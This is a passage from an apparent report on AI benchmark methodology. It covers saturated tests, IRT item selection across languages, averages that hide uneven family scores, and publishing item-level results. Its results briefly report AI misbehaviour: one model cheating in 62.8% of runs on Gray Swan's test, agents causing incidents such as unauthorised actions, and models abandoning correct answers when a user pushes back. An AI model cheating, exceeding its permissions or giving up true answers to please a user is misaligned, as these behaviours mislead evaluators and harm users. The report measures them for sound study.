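On a test with 100 routine items, scores of 99% and 97% are too close to tell apart, so an evaluator might call the family saturated and drop it. Model B would then win by 10 points, even though Model A would handle more of the company's requests. Small differences on common tasks can outweigh large ones on rare tasks, but the company would need several thousand routine items to measure a difference this small.

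Publishing two results avoids most of the conflict. One score ranks the models on items that separate them, and another records how often each model fails on the rest. The second should include each kind of work in proportion to how often people need it, whether or not the models differ on it.

Tests of dangerous capabilities need a different rule, because the reassuring result is a low score. A low score on WMDP-Bio, which asks multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, is some evidence that a model lacks that knowledge. Once a model answers nearly all the questions correctly, the test no longer provides that evidence, but it doesn't prove that the model could help someone make a weapon either, since answering such questions is only a small part of that task.

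A saturated test of a dangerous capability is still worth keeping for weaker models, because a low score can rule out the capability with little effort. For a model that passes nearly everything, the developer needs either a harder test that is closer to the real danger or safeguards that assume the capability is present. If the developer simply removes the test, readers lose evidence that the model has passed a level earlier models hadn't.

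### Objections to selecting items by discrimination

Selecting the items that best separate models makes a test depend on the models used for the selection. In the method of Hofmann and colleagues, all the items that no reference model solves get the same maximum difficulty. A new model that is better than every reference model will soon reach those items, and the method can't rank them by difficulty. The researchers recommend updating the estimates regularly. The physics problems in CritPt have a similar weakness at the other end of the difficulty range, because seven models determined which 30 problems the index leaves out.

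Adaptive selection appears to pick fewer items with wrong answer keys than random selection does. Hofmann and colleagues found that, on MMLU, a random set of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, while an adaptive set contained 0.01. Stronger models are usually marked wrong on mislabelled items, so IRT gives those items low discrimination.

Pall's count of the model pairs an item separates lacks this protection. IRT can also fail to flag an item that strong models pass because they memorised its answer, since success on it may still rise with estimated ability.

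Discrimination estimates may also fail to carry over to another language. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about 100 models on two translated benchmarks, MGSM (the same 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages) and a version of MMLU in seven languages. They fitted IRT separately in each language and compared the results.

Kendall's W measures agreement between languages and is 1 if every language puts the items in the same order. On MGSM, W was 0.526 for difficulty but only 0.185 for discrimination. With 11 languages, unrelated orders would give about 0.09. An item that is hard in one language therefore tends to be hard in others, but an item that separates models well in one language often doesn't in another. Refitting on separate halves of the models gave similar estimates within each language, so noise is unlikely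 to fully explain the disagreement between languages.

Dhar and colleagues then kept the most informative half of the items and checked how well it ranked models they had left out of the fitting. The table gives the median correlation between that ranking and the ranking on the full MMLU test, for items chosen in the same language and in a different one.

| Item properties used | Same language | Different language |
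|---|---|---|
| Difficulty alone, in a model without discrimination | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Difficulty and discrimination | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Difficulty, discrimination and guessing | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Adding discrimination made the shorter test worse in both columns. In the same language, choosing items at random gave about 0.7. The correlation of 1.00 is surprising, because half a test would rarely rank models exactly as the full test does unless the other half barely separates them. On MGSM, choosing items carefully made almost no difference. The methods had correlations of 0.95 to 0.97, compared with 0.96 for random items.

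The study covers only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the pattern may be different for the strongest models. An evaluator who wants to shorten a translated test could start by choosing items by the average proportion of models that solve them, which is simpler than choosing by difficulty with IRT and did as well across languages in the same experiments. Some items would still need checking, since difficulty shifted significantly between English and another language for 48% of the items tested on MGSM and 32% of those tested on MMLU.

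## What goes wrong when an average is read as uniform difficulty?

A correct average score can still mislead a reader who assumes that a model does about equally well on every part of the test. The reader may treat models with equal averages as interchangeable, expect the model with the highest average to be best at everything, or assume the test's title describes what the score measures.

### Equal averages, unequal models

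In the geochemistry results, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 169 of the 200 questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 171. Zhang and colleagues' breakdown by scenario shows large differences on some scenarios. On S18, Opus got all ten questions right and Sonnet got four. On S04, Opus got six right and Sonnet got all ten. The two models tied on 12 of the 21 scenarios.

An evaluator can test whether a ranking depends on a single family by leaving out each family in turn and comparing the models on the rest. If one model leads by G questions overall and by dᵢ questions on family i, its lead without that family is G − dᵢ. The other model takes the lead if dᵢ is larger than G.

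| Scenario left out | Opus | Sonnet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 169 | 171 | Sonnet leads by 2 |
| S04 | 163 | 161 | Opus leads by 2 |
| S12 | 162 | 162 | Tie |
| S18 | 159 | 167 | Sonnet leads by 8 |
| Any one of the others | | | Sonnet leads by 1 to 3 |

The ranking of these two models therefore depends on whether the developers happened to include S04. By contrast, Opus leads GPT-5.1 by 61 questions and by at most 8 on any one scenario, so it would still lead by at least 53 whichever scenario they had left out. This check takes seconds and needs only a table of family scores, so evaluators could run it routinely. But it can miss a lead that depends on two families together. For example, a model that leads by 5 questions overall and by 4 on each of two families still leads if either family is removed, but not if both are.

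The check also does not account for luck. Across the eleven scenarios with ten questions each, Opus's lead over Sonnet has a variance of 5.9, and luck alone would produce about 2.6. Without S18, whose questions appear to be defective, the variance falls to 2.0, so there is no sign of a real difference between the models in the other ten scenarios. Opus averaged 84.4% and Sonnet 84.1% over the original run and three reruns of the whole test, so the two models may be about equal at this task.

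A larger test gives better evidence that models with equal averages can differ. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) introduced GRIP, a suite of computer-generated images with questions about geometry, space and physics. The program that draws each image also computes the answers, so no human labels the data. Ten models accessed through online services each answered 8,500 questions in nine families.

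GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 had nearly equal averages, 54.4% and 54.2%. But Sonnet led by 51.4% to 39.4% on optical illusions and impossible objects, and GPT-5.6 Sol led by 51.8% to 45.0% on plane geometry. Luck is less likely to explain the gap on the optical family, which has 500 questions per model, than a gap on a ten-question scenario, although the five questions about each image aren't independent.

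The same two models differed much more when the researchers challenged their answers, either by asserting a wrong answer or by only expressing doubt. The researchers measured how often each model gave up a correct answer, then subtracted the rate at which it did so when simply asked for a final answer. The result was 38 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66 for Claude Sonnet 5. Someone who chose between them by accuracy alone would not see this difference.

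### Is the best model best everywhere?

*FDE-Gym* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the work of a forward-deployed engineer, someone a software vendor sends to work inside a customer's organisation. In one scenario, an executive at a drilling company asks for a daily summary email and a chat box, but the company is losing money because a script misclassifies its downtime. The agent has to find this out by questioning simulated staff and reading documents, then change the company's system.

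A score of 0 means the agent did no better than leaving the system alone, and 1 means it matched an expert's solution. The researchers subtract points for taking up the staff's time. The suite has 95 tasks in 20 scenarios, and the researchers ran each task three times with 13 model configurations. The table lists every model that scored highest on at least one scenario.

| Model | Average score | Scenarios on which it was best |
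|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.56 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.49 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.37 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.22 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.19 | 1 |

A customer who chose Opus 5.5 for its average would have the best model in 11 scenarios but not in the other nine. Some of those nine exceptions are probably due to luck, because each scenario has only three to eight tasks and the highest of 13 noisy scores is often a lucky one. Picking the best configuration for each task would raise the average from 0.56 to 0.70, but luck also affects that result, and nobody could make those picks without seeing the scores beforehand.

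A configuration can also be the best on a scenario and still do poorly. On five of the 20 scenarios, no configuration averaged 0.5 or higher. On a scenario about disputed revenue, Opus scored 0.12, Sonnet 0.27 and GPT-6 Astra −0.44, meaning Astra left the customer worse off. Scenario scores are themselves averages over quite different tasks. For the three leading models, the gap between the best and worst task in a typical scenario was 0.34 to 0.44.

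Even the overall winner depends on how the evaluator summarises the results. Yang, Yan and colleagues count a task as resolved if the agent scores at least 0.8 and causes no incident, such as an unauthorised action. By that measure, Sonnet resolved 15 tasks and Opus 14.

On other suites, the best model leads in nearly every family. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest average on GRIP, where it led in seven of the nine families, tied in one, and trailed Claude Opus 5 by 0.6 points in the last. But it came seventh on FDE-Gym, and it cheated in 62.8% of runs on Gray Swan's test, the highest rate among the models compared earlier. So a model can be consistent within one suite and still do badly on another.

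Results on single questions are much less predictable than results on families. Jawaid and colleagues show how all ten models answered five example questions. Of the two hardest, only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, seventh overall, solved the one about symmetry, and only GPT-5.6 Sol, fourth overall, solved the one about finding a path. The two strongest models failed both. With one answer per model, these successes could be luck, but they show why a ranking is a poor guide to any particular question.

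The wrong answers weren't independent either. On the path question, six of the nine models that failed gave the same answer, which results from ignoring a change described in the question. Treating these as six independent errors in a statistical test would overstate the evidence.

### Does the average reflect the stated subject?

A test's title names a subject, but its average depends on which parts of the subject the authors wrote most questions about. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, proposed a measure called Harmony to show how evenly a model's performance is spread over a benchmark. They calculated it for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, as follows:

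1. Divide the questions into k groups. Group i holds a share wᵢ of the questions, and the model's accuracy on it is aᵢ. The overall accuracy, μ, is the item-weighted average.
2. Measure how close each group's accuracy is to the overall accuracy with Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²). This is 1 if they are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart.
3. Multiply each Kᵢ by wᵢ, then divide by the total so that the results, p₁ to pₖ, add up to 1.
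4. Calculate Harmony as H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ)/log k.

H is 1 if all the groups are the same size and the model is equally accurate on each. It falls if one group holds most of the questions, or if some accuracies are far from the average. The constant b determines what counts as far. It is the larger of 2 percentage points and 1.48 times the median distance between the groups' accuracies and their median.

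The groups come from the model's behaviour instead of the benchmark's labels. Two questions count as similar if the model assigns similar probabilities to possible next words as it processes the correct answer. A clustering algorithm then forms between 2 and 20 groups. On a mixture of high school subjects from MMLU, the groups matched the real subjects moderately well, scoring 55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

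Uzunoğlu and colleagues use ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, as their main example of a misleading average. They describe it as overwhelmed by biology, which would let a model do well without knowing much physics or chemistry. Their breakdown for the Qwen3 models doesn't support this, because biology makes up only 24.1% of the questions, less than the 32.6% in a group labelled scientific principles and processes.

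The Qwen3 models are also about as accurate in biology as in everything else. The largest scores 83.6% on biology and 84.2% overall. The mix of subjects in ARC-Easy hardly affects their averages. Giving all seven groups equal weight leaves the largest model's average at 84.2% and changes the smallest model's only from 60.7% to 60.4%.

In college physics, one of the MMLU subjects, Qwen3-8B answered 59 of the 102 questions correctly and Qwen3-14B answered 71. Seven of those 12 extra correct answers came from a group of 17 questions labelled physics phenomena and applications, where the score rose from 3 to 10. A reported 12-point improvement in physics would therefore mostly reflect a sixth of the test. The larger model got one fewer electromagnetism question right, and both models got every solid-state physics question right.

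This example needs some caution because the groups are small and a language model wrote their labels after the clustering. The clusters also depend on how a model processes the questions, so they may group together questions that it tends to fail, which would exaggerate the differences between groups.

Harmony has a weakness as a warning sign. Because b grows with the distances between the groups, H barely reflects how large those distances are. On a benchmark with five groups of equal size, a model that scores 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 90% has a Harmony of 0.87, and so does one that scores 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%. In the invented lopsided suite from the start of the report, Model A scores 90% on its two weak families and Model B scores 40%, a difference that is obvious in a table of family scores, yet both have a Harmony of 0.90.

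### What is a point worth?

The same improvement in ability can add many points to an average or very few, depending on which families still have room for improvement. To illustrate, suppose that 80% of a test's items have a difficulty of 0 and 20% have a difficulty of 3, all with a discrimination of 1.5. Each new version of a model is one unit more able than the last. The two-parameter formula gives these scores:

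| Ability | Easy items | Hard items | Average | Gain in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 1.1% | 40.2% | |
| 1 | 81.8% | 4.7% | 66.4% | 26.1 |
| 2 | 95.3% | 18.2% | 79.9% | 13.5 |
| 3 | 98.9% | 50.0% | 89.1% | 9.3 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 81.8% | 96.2% | 7.0 |

Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that progress had slowed to about a quarter of its original pace, although ability rose by the same amount each time. On the hard items, the gains grew from 3.6 points to almost 32. Those items are only a fifth of the test, so once the model gets the easy ones right, even a large gain on the hard ones raises the average only slightly.

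Real scores can be just as uneven. In the geochemistry breakdown, Opus 4.6 answered all 87 questions in ten of the scenarios correctly. All 31 of its errors were in the other eleven scenarios, where it got 82 of 113 questions right (73%), so any further progress on this test has to come from those eleven.

Raw percentages on different families also have different baselines. GRIP asks five questions about each image. The fourth needs several steps of reasoning, and the fifth asks what would happen if part of the scene changed. All 16 models in the study scored higher on the fifth question than on the fourth, so the fifth looks easier.

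But a program that always gave the most common answer would also do better on the fifth question, scoring 41.4% compared with 27.5% on the fourth. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 37.7% on the fourth question to 47.4% on the fifth, while its lead over that program fell from 10.2 points to 6.0. Only three of the ten online models had a larger lead over the program on the fifth question than on the fourth.

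A model can average near zero on FDE-Gym and still do damage on many tasks. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.03 but scored below zero on 44 of the 95 tasks, and on those tasks the customer would have done better without it. Its better results on other tasks offset the negative scores.

A user whose work resembles one family should look at that family's score. For mixed work, the user can weight the family scores by how often each kind of work comes up. Family scores help only if some family in the test resembles the user's work. Yang, Yan and colleagues compared FDE-Gym with three benchmarks of coding and financial research. The best results on those three were 88%, 90% and 61%, while the best of the compared models resolved 15% of the FDE-Gym tasks.

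The difference seems to lie in finding out what the customer hasn't said. The three leading models resolved 11 to 13 of the 20 original tasks when the instructions stated all the rules, but 1 to 7 when they had to discover the rules themselves. An average over well-specified tasks doesn't measure that skill.

### The case for averages

People still need a single number for many decisions. A company that will use one model for all its work has to weigh that model's strengths against its weaknesses. An average does this by a rule that anyone can check, while a reader with a table of 20 family scores can easily pick whichever scores support a decision already made.

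An average is also much less noisy than the family scores it combines. For a model that gets 85% of questions right, the standard error is 2.5 points on 200 questions and 11.3 points on 10. A user who chose a model by its score on one small family might do worse than one who relied on the average.

The overall ranking is often a good guide to the ranking within each family. On GRIP, the correlation between the two was 0.90 on average and 0.76 for the optical family, the least typical one. These correlations are high partly because the ten models' overall scores range from 41% to 69%. Models with closer scores would change places more often. But a buyer choosing between a strong model and a clearly weaker one can usually use the average to pick the better model for most families.

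The average can even improve the estimate for a single family, because of regression to the mean. Opus 4.6 got five of the ten S05 questions right but averaged 83% over the eleven geochemistry scenarios with ten questions each, so a reasonable forecast of its score on new questions like those in S05 is about 60%.

These arguments work best when the families mostly measure the same ability. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that professional standards for educational and psychological tests call for evidence of this whenever people use one score to summarize ability. AI developers seldom provide this evidence.

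### What to publish with an average

A few additions would let readers check most of these problems for themselves:

- the number of items in each family, each model's number of correct answers, and the weighting used for the average
- each family's contribution to the gap between the main models, and how their ranking changes when each family is left out
- the score on each family for a program that always gives the most common answer
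- the number of runs, and an interval for each family score as well as for the average

Readers would still have to accept the publisher's choice of families. With results for every item, they could divide the test differently, compare two models question by question, or look for questions that strong models fail and weak ones pass. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that publishing such results should be the default. The releases would include each item's content, the test conditions, the models' responses and the scores. Every evaluation already produces this information, but evaluators routinely discard it after calculating the average.

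To show that this is practical, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. It stores the original question separately from the exact text a model received, because evaluators often present the same question in different ways. Keeping the responses also lets evaluators correct the scoring later. Jawaid and colleagues had saved every reply on GRIP, so they could later add a check that accepted correct answers in unexpected wording, without rerunning any model.

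The strongest reason against publishing everything is that developers may train their models on the questions, deliberately or not. According to the paper, this risk and the work of coordinating a common format are both manageable. Some evaluators prefer to keep most of their material private. Gray Swan doesn't publish its test items, and Yang, Yan and colleagues hold back 75 of their 95 tasks and all the expert solutions.

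A compromise is to publish each model's result on every item, with a family label and a code number in place of the question. That is enough to calculate gap contributions, recalculate results with families left out, and compare models item by item. But outsiders couldn't confirm that a suspicious item is faulty without seeing it. Researchers found the 42 defective geochemistry questions only because they had the questions and could run them through the simulator again.
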